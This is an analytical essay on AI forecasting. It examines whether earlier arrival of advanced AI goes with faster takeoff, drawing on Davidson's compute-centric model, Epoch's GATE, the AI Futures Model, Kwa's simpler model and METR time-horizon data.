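Newer measurements also complicate the forecast. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, the time horizon still doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. The first rate is about 3.6-fold growth a year and the second almost sevenfold. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, at 320 minutes. Five more doublings would bring that to about 170 hours, roughly a working month. At 131 days each, they would take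 less than two years, so AI would reach a one-month horizon in the second half of 2027. That is before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins, so the slowdown would affect only progress beyond that horizon.

The faster rate may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes part of it to rapid growth in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training used a sizable share of computing. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. The older set gives a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023.

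These forecasts are getting harder to check. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and both a working week and a working month are well above that. OpenAI's plans have also changed. According to Futurism, the company told investors in February 2026 that it was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, well under half of an earlier $1.4 trillion commitment. The lower total doesn't show when growth will slow, because that depends on how the spending is spread over the years. It also isn't clear that the new target is lower than the projection in the research note, which was a different figure from the $1.4 trillion.

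### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to treat the start date and the duration as independent. In the four-scenario forecast above, takeoff has a 25% chance of ending within four years. If a simulation draws the start and the duration separately from the same four scenarios, that chance falls to 12.5%. The simulation also gives a 12.5% chance of an end ten or more years away, although every scenario ends within nine. A forecaster could not have spotted the error in the early end from the covariance alone, because the start date and the duration have a negative covariance, which normally suggests that independent draws make a very early end look too likely.

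Another mistake is to treat one cause as the whole explanation. Someone who thinks of AI progress only as growth in computing will take any early arrival as a sign of fast growth, and so expect a short takeoff. In the four scenarios, a start in three years means fast growth and a one-year takeoff, but a start in four years means a large gap and a three-year takeoff. A forecaster who learns that takeoff is starting early has to check whether effective compute has grown faster than expected. If it hasn't, the start milestone must have needed less of it than the forecaster thought, and the early start is no reason to raise the estimate of growth.

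The relation can also differ between early and late dates. In the four scenarios, takeoff starts in three, four, six and eight years and lasts one, three, two and one years respectively. Later starts go with shorter takeoffs from the second scenario onwards, but the earliest start also has a one-year takeoff. A compute slowdown could produce a similar pattern over decades, with takeoffs getting longer at first and then shorter again if unused hardware built up after the slowdown. A single correlation can hide such changes, so a forecaster can instead write down an expected duration for each of several start dates, such as 2028, 2032 and 2040.

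## Reading the relation off Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model simulates how fast effective compute grows and how much AI speeds up that growth, both of which the small model above took as given. Two of its results seem to contradict each other. Early AGI goes with a fast takeoff across all the simulations, but with a slow one among simulations in which AGI is equally hard to build.

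### How the model works

Davidson starts from the training requirement, the amount of compute that would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. He takes its probability distribution from Bio Anchors, an earlier report in which Cotra estimated the requirement from comparisons with biology, such as the computing done by the human brain. The median requirement is about 10^36 FLOP, more than 11 orders of magnitude above the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP used in the largest training run at the time.

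The second ingredient is the distance in effective compute between the start and end milestones, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap. Davidson's best guess for this gap is 4 orders of magnitude, so AI reaches the 20% mark at 10^32 effective FLOP and the 100% mark at 10^36. The model interpolates between them.

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for that figure is thin, and therefore gives a wide range of 1 to 8 OOMs. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as its predecessor GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 5 OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and IQ among people suggest only 1 or 2. The gap would also be narrow if the tasks within a job are so entangled that AI could hardly take over a fifth of them without being able to take over all of them. It would exceed 5 OOMs if AI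 could learn the easiest fifth from exercises lasting seconds but needed exercises lasting months to learn the rest.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer objected that Davidson should not have averaged several of these figures as if they were estimates, because they are lower bounds. The reviewer also doubted that progress within one skill is good evidence of the distance between the easiest paid task and the hardest. AI had already passed the whole range of human ability in some games while barely entering that range in other areas. If the reviewer is right, the gap is probably wider than 4 OOMs.

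The third step is to work out how fast developers cross the gap. The effective compute of the largest training run is a product of three things:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rates of the three therefore add together. Davidson assumes that investment accelerates at a "wake-up" point, when AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks. After that, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Research spending improves software and hardware, with diminishing returns that Davidson fitted to past data.

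Finally, AI speeds up its own development. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research field, the human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. If AI also does its own half in much greater volume, output can rise further, up to about eight times the original level on Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks. Faster research raises effective compute, which lets AI take over more tasks. The simulation repeats this calculation at each time step.

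### From eight years to three

Davidson's simple division of distance by speed gave eight years. The full model adds bottlenecks and gives about 12 years with human research alone. Including AI's help in the best-guess scenario brings that down to about 5.

Davidson then replaced the single best guesses with ranges. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how the research group Epoch AI coded the model and ran a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 random draws of the parameters. If a draw implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, Davidson drew again. This removed many draws that combined an easy AGI with a wide gap. The median gap fell to 3.3 OOMs, and the median takeoff to about four years. Some draws also made AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI was already doing much of the research when takeoff began.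 This shortened takeoff by about another year.

| Estimate | Takeoff from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Toy model, human research only | 8 years |
| Full model, human research only | 12 years |
| Full model, best guesses | 5 years |
| Monte Carlo, median | 2.9 years |
| Monte Carlo, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 years |

Davidson's personal range was even wider, from 0.3 to 20 years at the same percentiles, with a median of 3. The model leaves out sudden jumps in ability and everyday delays, and Davidson adjusted for them by hand.

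### Why an easier AGI means a faster takeoff

One reason is that the training requirement for AGI limits the size of the gap. Davidson judged that 10^27 effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest training run at the time, would not be enough for AI to do 20% of tasks. The gap can then be at most 9 OOMs if AGI takes 10^36 effective FLOP, and at most 4 if it takes 10^31. Anyone who thinks AGI takes as little as 10^31 has to rule out the wider gaps, and with them most of the long takeoffs.

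The other reason is that developers can enlarge a training run quickly by using more of the chips that already exist. Davidson estimated that in 2023 there was room to raise the largest run's share of the world's chips by 3 to 4 OOMs, but that only 1 to 2 would be left by 2030. If AGI is easy, takeoff begins while much of this room remains. The same increase in share also covers a larger part of a narrow gap. If one OOM comes from a larger share of chips, crossing a 4-OOM gap at human-only speeds takes about eight years, while crossing a 2-OOM gap takes only two or three.

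To see how much the training requirement matters, Davidson lowered its median from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year then rises from about 25% to about 40%. Those two probabilities are Davidson's own, after the adjustments by hand. The simulations themselves moved the same way:

| | Median requirement of 10^36 | Median requirement of 10^31 |
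|---|---|---|
| Median year of full automation | 2043 | 2034 |
| Median takeoff | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 90th percentile of takeoff | 12.5 years | 6.1 years |
| Davidson's probability of takeoff under a year | 25% | 40% |

The report also plots arrival against takeoff. The horizontal axis is the first year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, and the vertical axis is how many years earlier it could first automate 20% of them. Because this dates arrival by the end of takeoff, it has a built-in bias towards showing that earlier arrival goes with faster takeoff. The corner of the plot for early arrival and slow takeoff must also be empty, because AI could not do 20% of tasks in 2023. AGI in 2028 therefore can't have followed a ten-year takeoff, although AGI in 2060 can.

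A rough check against the simulation tables suggests that the pattern also holds if arrival means the start of takeoff. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles, the start date runs from 2030 to 2059, a range of 29 years, and the duration has a range of about 6 years. If the two were unrelated, their variances would add, and the end date would have a range of about 30 years. Its actual range is about 37 years, from 2033 to 2070. Late starts must therefore tend to go with long takeoffs, so the covariance between start date and duration is also positive. Percentile ranges don't combine exactly as standard deviations do, but the difference between 30 and 37 is large.

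Davidson built some of this pattern into the model by correlating the parameters, so that draws with a low training requirement tended to have a narrow gap and fast-growing investment. If training AGI takes more compute, there is more room for systems that need less compute and do part of the work, and investment can grow faster from a lower base. However, Davidson thought the correlations were probably too strong and made the extreme outcomes more extreme. Without them, the cap on the gap would still produce a tendency for earlier AGI to go with faster takeoff, but a weaker one. The reviewer asked for the correlation, across all the simulations, of each parameter with takeoff speed and with the AGI date, which would make it easier to see which inputs drive the pattern.

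### The opposite result when difficulty is fixed

The small model already accounts for Davidson's tradeoff. If the training requirement stays the same, a takeoff two years shorter delays full automation by three years, so takeoff starts five years later. Earlier arrival therefore goes with slower takeoff whichever milestone counts as arrival, and the pattern is stronger when arrival means the start of takeoff. Christiano's 2018 claim that slower takeoff means faster progress rests on a similar comparison.

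The trade assumes that only the gap changes. But whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also limit how much AI can help with research before it masters them. The model gives a slower takeoff and a later AGI, with the same training requirement, when the gap is 7 OOMs instead of 4, research has stronger bottlenecks, and AI can't make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer. The three-for-two rate therefore describes only the effect of changing the gap, and a slow takeoff can have other causes.

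The model also exaggerates the trade-off, because its formula stretches the whole scale of difficulty, including the part below 20%. Suppose you raise the AGI requirement from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and widen the gap to 7 OOMs, so that the 20% mark stays at 10^32. You have changed your mind only about the hardest tasks, but the model also makes the easiest tasks easier, which brings the wake-up point forward by about two and a half years. If the easiest tasks kept their original difficulty, takeoff in this example would last 11 years instead of 8.6.

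### Which effect dominates

The two results are compatible because they compare different sets of possible worlds. The law of total covariance splits the covariance between arrival date and transition duration into a part within each level of AGI difficulty and a part between levels. The first part is negative because of the gap, while the second is positive because, on average, AGI arrives earlier and the transition is faster when AGI is easier to develop.

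Differences in difficulty matter most across the Monte Carlo analysis. Davidson ranked the training requirement as the most important parameter for takeoff speed and the gap as the second. The gap can't account for most of the spread in AGI dates. In the published percentiles, the middle 60% of takeoff lengths span about 6 years, which at the three-for-two rate would move the AGI date by less than 10 years, while the middle 60% of AGI dates span 38 years.

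For an individual forecaster, the relation may depend on what they are uncertain about. Someone unsure how hard AGI is who learns that it needs less compute than they expected should bring the date forward and shorten the takeoff. But suppose someone is confident that AGI needs 10^32 FLOP, and then sees AI do a fifth of cognitive work at 10^27. If that gap of five orders of magnitude is wider than they expected, they should still bring the date forward, but lengthen the takeoff.

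### What later recalibrations found

Davidson's dates are now mainly of historical interest. Astral Codex Ten remarked in 2023 that a wake-up around 2034 already felt "way too conservative". A recalibration in early 2025 raised the growth of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold. It also cut the training requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32, on the estimate that existing AI could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The model's standard settings had put full automation in 2040. Faster growth alone moved it to 2034, the lower requirement alone to 2032, and both together to late 2028. The average was about 2030 after allowing for a later slowdown and for more and less aggressive scenarios.

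The recalibration also cut the estimate of "crunch time", the period from society's wake-up to full automation, from four years to two or three. Arrival came earlier and takeoff got faster, but the date moved by a decade and the duration by only a year or two. Faster growth in effective compute can explain the shorter crunch time, as in the uncertain-growth case of the small model. A narrower gap can't, because the central scenario kept the same gap.

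The way the recalibration set the training requirement matters more for the joint forecast than its dates do. Davidson had fixed the distance to AGI and subtracted the gap to find the start of takeoff. The recalibration started from existing AI, at about 10^27 effective FLOP, and added the assumed remaining distance to full automation, a little over 5 OOMs. With this method, a wider gap both delays AGI and lengthens takeoff. The closer AI comes to the start milestone, the more sense it makes to measure from the present. Uncertainty about the gap then adds to the pattern in which an earlier end date goes with a faster takeoff, and the three-for-two trade loses most of its relevance.

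The most aggressive scenario in the recalibration had AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened. It assumed fast growth and a narrow gap, and the most conservative scenario assumed slow growth and a wide gap. Scenarios chosen this way will always show early arrival going with a fast transition, so these three are not evidence that the two go together.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a successor to Davidson's model that connects AI development to a model of the world economy. It keeps Davidson's gap but simplifies the automation rule. Let T be the effective compute needed to automate every task, and let Δ be the gap in OOMs. Automation begins to rise at T/10^Δ, and each further OOM automates an equal share of tasks until all are automated at T. With a gap of 4 OOMs, each OOM automates a quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start.

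In *GATE*, T and Δ are separate settings. Lowering T alone makes takeoff start sooner but doesn't shorten the distance to cross afterwards. This is the case in the small model where only the distance to the start is uncertain, and it produces no correlation between when takeoff starts and how fast it goes unless conditions change over time. Davidson's cap on the gap made earlier takeoffs faster, but that pattern appears in *GATE* only if the user moves both settings together.

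Investment also works differently. An imaginary planner sets it to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. The planner foresees the gains from automation and spends heavily before they arrive. Epoch AI says the default settings put 20% of world output into AI development immediately, which it calls unrealistic. If developers did invest this early, less of the rapid growth in spending would be left for takeoff, and Davidson's second reason for the early-fast pattern would weaken.

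In the early results, the world could gather enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even on conservative assumptions, and the economic gains arrived over about a decade. In a later test, Epoch AI added investor uncertainty, obstacles to workers changing jobs and research benefits that investors don't capture. World output still grew by 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks.

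These figures are a poor guide to takeoff duration. Epoch AI describes them as conditional forecasts, not its own expectations, and considers them more useful for the general dynamics than for the numbers. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model, argued that its assumptions in effect ignore superhuman performance. *Comments from Ryan* reported that even the model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median takeoff. Training also loses its value in the model once AI can do every human task, so the simulations can't show how long the step from AGI to superintelligence would take.

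### What the simplifications do to the correlation

Both models rank every AI system on a single scale of effective compute, and the cap on the gap depends on this. If AGI is 5 OOMs away on that scale, the gap can't be 8. But the last tasks may need something besides compute, such as a new kind of algorithm. AI could then do a fifth of cognitive work soon and still take decades to do the rest, even if AGI needed little compute. This possibility weakens the early-fast pattern.

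The reviewer raised a related problem with treating software as a simple multiplier. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gains more from extra computing than the design it replaced, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run. By the reviewer's calculation, measuring the advantage at 10^24 FLOP and applying it at 10^36 understates it by a factor of about 150. The correction is largest where AGI needs the most computing. It would bring the latest arrivals forward and shorten their takeoffs, which would reduce the covariance without changing the sign of the correlation.

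The model also omits sudden jumps in ability. The reviewer would not have been shocked if some new technique had led rapidly to AGI within a few years. Davidson gave about a 6% chance of a jump somewhere around human level that equaled more than ten years of earlier progress. If such jumps are as likely late as early, they add short takeoffs at every date and weaken the correlation. They strengthen it if they occur mainly in cases where AGI arrives soon.

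Neither model includes data. A shortage of good training data that slowed AI throughout would delay the start of takeoff and lengthen it, so uncertainty about such a shortage would add to the early-fast pattern. A shortage that affected only the hardest tasks would lengthen takeoff without moving the start. Uncertainty about that kind of shortage would raise the end-dated covariance but not the start-dated one.

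Davidson's model also assumes that companies put new AI to work at once. Adding six months to every takeoff would not change the covariance, but real delays also postpone AI's help with research. This matters most in the shortest takeoffs, which may be over before the help arrives. Such delays should therefore lengthen fast takeoffs proportionally more than slow ones and flatten the relation. Davidson partly allowed for delays by assuming a narrower gap. The reviewer doubted that this was an adequate substitute, because growth can keep accelerating only if the delay between inventing a technique and using it shrinks towards zero.

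The takeoff percentiles cover only simulations that reach full automation by 2100, which excludes about 11% of them. This could bias the correlation in either direction. Runs with a late start and a long takeoff are the most likely to miss the 2100 cutoff, and excluding them makes the link between early arrival and fast takeoff look weaker than it is. But Davidson thought that avoiding AGI even until 2060 would probably take both a high training requirement and a narrow gap. Such runs would be late and fast, and excluding them makes the link look stronger than it is. The problem is small for a forecaster who puts little probability on dates near the end of the century.

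All of these results concern the years before AGI. Davidson's best guess was that going from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people chose to slow down. If AGI took less than 10^28 FLOP to train, developers might not have enough compute to run the number of copies needed to speed up research much, but Davidson still expected they could reach superintelligence within a year.

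## Reading the relation off the AI Futures Model

Davidson's takeoff figures end at AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers a later period, from the automation of coding to superintelligence, and in its simulations, too, earlier arrival tends to go with faster takeoff. Arrival here means the start of takeoff, so the pattern can't arise just because a faster takeoff ends sooner. But part of it comes from a correlation that the forecasters built into the model.

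### The three stages

The model simulates software research at a leading AI company. It uses the same equations throughout, but the forecasters divide each run into three stages because what drives progress changes.

**Automating coding.** This stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), which could replace the company's whole coding staff while using 5% of its computing power. To date the AC, the forecasters extrapolated METR's time horizons and guessed how long a horizon the AC would need. They then adjusted the trend downwards for slower growth in computing and staff, and upwards for AI's help with AI research. They also preferred a superexponential trend, in which each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, because an AI that outperformed people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

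**Automating research taste.** Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. With an AC, a company can write the code for an experiment quickly, but limited computing power still restricts how many experiments it can run, so choosing the right ones matters a lot. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher. It is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, if its taste improves quickly, and if the shortage of computing power for experiments is mild.

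Once AI does all of the research, the model simulates its self-improvement up to superintelligence. The forecasters define superintelligence as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI gets there within months in some simulations, but in others self-improvement slows down and AI can't reach superintelligence until more computing power is available.

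### What b measures

In the last stage, better research taste yields more progress from each experiment, but each software improvement makes the next one harder to find. The forecasters compare these two effects with a number called b. They define it for a case where full automation has arrived and only research taste is still improving, with computing power and coding ability fixed. In that case, b is the time AI takes to double its speed-up of research, divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, each doubling is faster than the last.

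The formula is

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

where m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of software efficiency, and β measures how fast research gets harder. In the median case of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. By the time taste has doubled, software efficiency has doubled about four times, and further progress takes about 2.4 times as much research effort. The better taste supplies only twice as much, so the next doubling takes 1.2 times as long.

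Small differences in b add up. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and that b stays constant:

| b | Second doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.2 months | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 7.2 months | 13 years |

Takeoffs in the model are faster than this for any given b, because the company keeps adding computing power and better coding still helps a little. So an intelligence explosion that would fizzle if it were driven by taste alone can still reach superintelligence.

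The weakest input is m. The forecasters had no direct measurements of AI's research taste, so they based m on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. If m were 27% higher, b would be exactly 1. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo was already using 3. Results based on Lifland's parameters are therefore on the cautious side by the project's standards.

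### The correlation in the simulations

The forecasters compared the new model with the one they had published alongside *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. The older model's median b was about 0.7. With Lifland's parameters, 38% of the new model's simulations have a b below 1, and 17% have one below 0.7. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% are below 0.7. (The superhuman coder was the older model's headline milestone and is somewhat harder to reach than the AC.)

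An early arrival thus roughly doubles the chance of self-improvement as aggressive as in the older model. The link is moderate, since almost two thirds of the 2027 arrivals still have a b of 0.7 or more. Conversely, a simulation with a b below 0.7 is about twice as likely as the average simulation to reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

The comparison probably understates how much faster early takeoffs are, because b leaves out growth in computing power. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland expected growth in computing and staff to slow a lot in the 2030s if AGI had not arrived by then. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, uses a projection close to the AI Futures Model's. In the note's projection, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly, down to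 1.25-fold a year by 2058. Three years at the early rate multiply computing power by about 18, compared with about 4 for three years in the mid-2040s. Late takeoffs would therefore tend to be slower even with the same b, especially in the 62% of simulations where better taste alone can't make progress accelerate.

### What the model derives and what it assumes

The forecasters give two reasons for the correlation. One is that some parameters strengthen the effects of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. β is a plausible example. If β is lower, research gets harder more slowly, so software improves faster on the way to the AC and b is lower afterwards. Lowering β from 0.315 to 0.2 in the formula reduces b from 1.2 to about 0.87. In Kwa's model, which has no separate research taste, a higher β is one of the two changes that most delay the automation of AI research.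 If a forecaster is unsure about β, this part of the correlation follows from the equations.

The other reason is that the forecasters assumed coding and taste improve at correlated speeds. A simulation with fast progress in coding is therefore more likely to have fast progress in taste, and so a lower b. The published figures don't show how much of the rise from 17% to 35% comes from this assumption. The forecasters could find out by rerunning the simulations with the two speeds drawn independently. If the 35% fell most of the way back to 17%, the rise would mainly reflect their own opinion that the two speeds are correlated.

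That opinion has some merit. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, reasoned similarly in August 2026. P-Zero's preliminary results suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and Halstead took this as a sign that human-level coding was nearer too.

But much of research taste may be harder to train than coding, because nobody can check the answers quickly. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) distinguishes skill at finding small-scale results that will hold up at full scale from skill at judging whether the thing measured is worth improving. Developers can train the first skill with quick feedback, but not the second. In ronbodkin's variant of the AI Futures Model, AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually everything arrives in June 2027 if both skills improve equally fast, and in February 2029 if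 the second improves at a sixth of that speed. In that case, a short takeoff might not follow even if AI masters coding early.

If coding proved unexpectedly hard to automate, AI might have much better research taste by the time it mastered coding, and the second stage would be short. The model can't produce this possible early-slow effect by itself, because it assumes that AI's taste at the AC milestone is a separate parameter, which the forecasters set directly.

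The correlation is more credible for the stretch from the AC to the superhuman AI researcher than for the whole takeoff. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the model treats the step from superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-level AI as just another milestone of AI research. People with long timelines usually think this step depends on other things, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. If they are right, fast automation of AI research is weak evidence about how long the step takes. The AI Futures Project itself describes its translation from research skill to general ability as very rough.

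### Kokotajlo's doubt

Kokotajlo, who helped write the model, doubted its correlation. Part of him expected late takeoffs to be extremely fast because a lot of computing power would have accumulated by then, and the first methods to cross the relevant thresholds would use it inefficiently. Developers could then make large gains quickly by improving those methods on chips they already had.

Neither point affects b, which depends only on β and m. Later takeoffs do start with more computing power in the model, but the simulations still show the early-fast pattern, so Kokotajlo's argument holds only if the effect is stronger than the model assumes. He presented the argument as something to think about further and gave no numbers.

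Kwa's simulations give the doubt some indirect support. The combined pool of human and AI coders has much less computing power per coder than today if automation comes around 2030, but about as much if it comes around 2035. An early takeoff might therefore begin with a worse shortage of computing power for experiments. Kwa's model doesn't cover what happens next, so it can't show whether that shortage would outweigh the reasons for the early-fast pattern.

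Kokotajlo also trusted the model less on takeoff than on arrival. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about the parameters. The simulations vary the parameters but keep the equations fixed, so the 17% and 35% leave out uncertainty about the equations, which worried him most. A forecaster who shares this worry should treat the model's correlation as one estimate among several and give some weight to a correlation of the opposite sign.

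### From simulations to a personal forecast

The forecasters adjust the model's output to reach their own forecasts. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the AC from late 2030 to mid 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He also adjusted toward a faster takeoff, raising his probability of going from the AC to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, largely because the model leaves out AI's help with hardware design and production and with the wider economy.

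Lifland had separate reasons for adjusting toward later arrival and faster takeoff, so the two adjustments together don't imply an early-slow view. They changed each forecast without specifying how arrival and takeoff speed are related. As with Ana, Ben and Chen, many joint forecasts would fit the same two curves.

Lifland's medians do rule out one of them, a pattern in which earlier arrival always goes with faster takeoff. In the AXRP interview he put the median for the AC at about 2032 and for superintelligence at about 2036, although his median for the time between them was only two years. He explained a similar mismatch, for top-expert-level AI, by the long tails of the two distributions he was adding. In an invented example, the AC arrives in 2, 4 or 12 years and takeoff lasts 1, 2 or 10 years, with each value equally likely and the two independent. The medians are 4 and 2, but the median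 end is 12 years away, because a long delay in either part is enough to make the end late. If earlier arrival always went with faster takeoff, the end would come in 3, 6 or 22 years, and its median would be 6, the sum of the other two. The same pattern would put Lifland's median for superintelligence at about 2034. His forecast must therefore contain a weaker link, or none, if his rough figures are accurate.

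Halstead's August 2026 method keeps each simulation's AC date paired with its takeoff length, measured here from the AC to top-expert-level AI. Halstead thought the model was too confident of an early AC, so he reduced the chance of one by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He then reweighted the simulations to match his own distribution of AC dates. The calculation looks roughly like this, with the figures rounded and grouped into three periods. The last column is invented.

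| AC arrives | Model | Halstead | Weight of each simulation | Chance of takeoff under a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 | 40% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 20% | 1 | 25% |
| 2035 or later | 10% | 20% | 2 | 10% |

Each simulation with a late AC now counts double, so its takeoff length does too. This lowers the overall chance of a takeoff under a year from 34% to 31%, although Halstead has changed only his view of arrival. If he had moved the arrival dates and left the takeoff curve alone, the chance would have stayed at 34%.

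Reweighting doesn't change the model's spread of takeoff lengths for any given AC date, so the forecast keeps the model's correlation, including the part that the forecasters assumed. If Kokotajlo's doubt is justified, Halstead's method doubles the weight of the simulations whose takeoffs are too slow. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used a stricter version of the method, keeping only the simulations that matched a new estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress.

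### Caps and floors on takeoff length

Halstead also capped the takeoff length in each simulation, because the model ignores AI's help with hardware research and he thought that help would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. Each simulation had equal odds of a two-year cap, a five-year cap, a ten-year cap or no cap. This halves the chance of a takeoff longer than five years. A takeoff that would have lasted twelve years has a one in four chance of keeping its full length, and on average it shrinks to a little over seven years.

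At the other end, he worried that an idealised model might miss research steps that have to happen one after another. With 25% probability, he raised any takeoff shorter than six months to six months, so a three-month takeoff usually stays at three months.

Halstead set these limits without regard to the AC date, but they still weaken the correlation because they bring the longest and shortest takeoffs closer together. Suppose an early AC and one eight years later are equally likely, and that the early one always leads to a one-year takeoff and the later one to a twelve-year takeoff. The covariance between AC date and takeoff length is then +22. With the limits applied, the late takeoff averages 7.25 years, and the covariance falls to +12.5. The sign stays the same as long as a later arrival makes a takeoff more likely to exceed any given length. A forecaster who agreed with Kokotajlo could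 set tighter upper limits for later AC dates, which could reverse the sign.

The project's August 2026 update weakened the pattern at the fast end in another way. In earlier versions, software improvements took effect immediately. The new version simulates the training run a company needs before it can use them, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

### How one parameter can blur the correlation

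Kwa built the simpler model partly because the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and is hard to understand. His has eight. Its central equation is

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where S is software efficiency, S′ is how fast it rises, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power help. As in Davidson's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do. At 99% automation there are a hundred times as many people for each of those tasks. The share f rises with effective compute but never reaches 100%.

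The median simulation passes 99% automation of AI research in 2032. Kwa regards this as a forecast of arrival only, because the model doesn't include superhuman research taste, which would speed up what follows. The model can therefore support or challenge the arrival date in a joint forecast of arrival and takeoff, but it doesn't show how arrival date correlates with takeoff speed.

Kwa's main criticism of the AI Futures Model concerns the parameter that sets how superexponentially time horizons grow. Changing it could move the forecast arrival of the AC from 2028 to 2049. METR's note argues that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine this parameter.

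The parameter affects progress toward the AC but doesn't appear in the formula for b. Uncertainty about it therefore spreads out the arrival dates without strengthening the link through b, which weakens the correlation. Suppose the causes that arrival and takeoff share give the arrival date a standard deviation of three years, and takeoff length has a standard deviation of two years and a correlation of 0.6 with the arrival date. If the relation is linear, learning that the AC will come five years earlier than expected shortens the expected takeoff by two years. Now suppose there is also an unrelated source of uncertainty about the arrival date, with a standard deviation of four years. The covariance stays at 3.6, but the correlation falls to 0.36, and the same news shortens the expected takeoff by only about nine months.

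The 35% figure has the same weakness. Some simulations reach a superhuman coder in 2027 because their time horizons grow very superexponentially, which is no reason to expect a low b. If the forecasters allowed a wider or narrower range for the growth parameter, the share could change without any new evidence about takeoff.

The parameter can also strengthen the early-fast pattern because computing power may grow more slowly in later years. In Kwa's projection, it grows by a factor of 2.6 a year in 2028 but only about 1.5 in 2049, so an AC that arrived in 2049 would tend to have a slower takeoff. But this relies on a guess about chip supply more than two decades ahead.

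In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reduced its dependence on the parameter by adding two other ways to forecast when the AC arrives. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters trust most, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 at the time, that it would be 20 at the AC, and that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Superexponential growth matters much less in this method because the end point is only a few doublings away.

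The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident about arrival. That agreement is not evidence about how fast takeoff would be. The range of arrival dates also remained wide, with Halstead giving the AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after January 2050.

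## Allowing for hardware overhang

Kokotajlo's doubt about the AI Futures Model is part of an older line of argument about hardware overhang, the spare computing capacity that a new AI could use at once. Overhang is the main reason people give for expecting a gradual transition if advanced AI arrives early and a sharp one if it arrives late. Simulations by both Davidson and the AI Futures Project tend to show the opposite.

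### The argument from 2010

Shulman and Sandberg started from a popular argument about when AI would arrive. In Sandberg's talk *Why early singularities are softer*, the argument runs that processors as powerful as the human brain become cheap by about 2040, human-level AI follows within 30 years, and an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI improving AI, comes by 2070. The talk was based on Shulman and Sandberg's paper *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which describes a variant that allows two decades to develop the software and puts human-level AI before 2060.

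Sandberg thought the first step plausible. The second is weaker, because someone can own a powerful processor without knowing how to write an AI for it. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Better hardware helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but new software often brought bigger jumps. Progress may depend on rare insights and on experiments that have to happen one after another, so ten thousand researchers probably can't do in one year what a thousand could do in ten.

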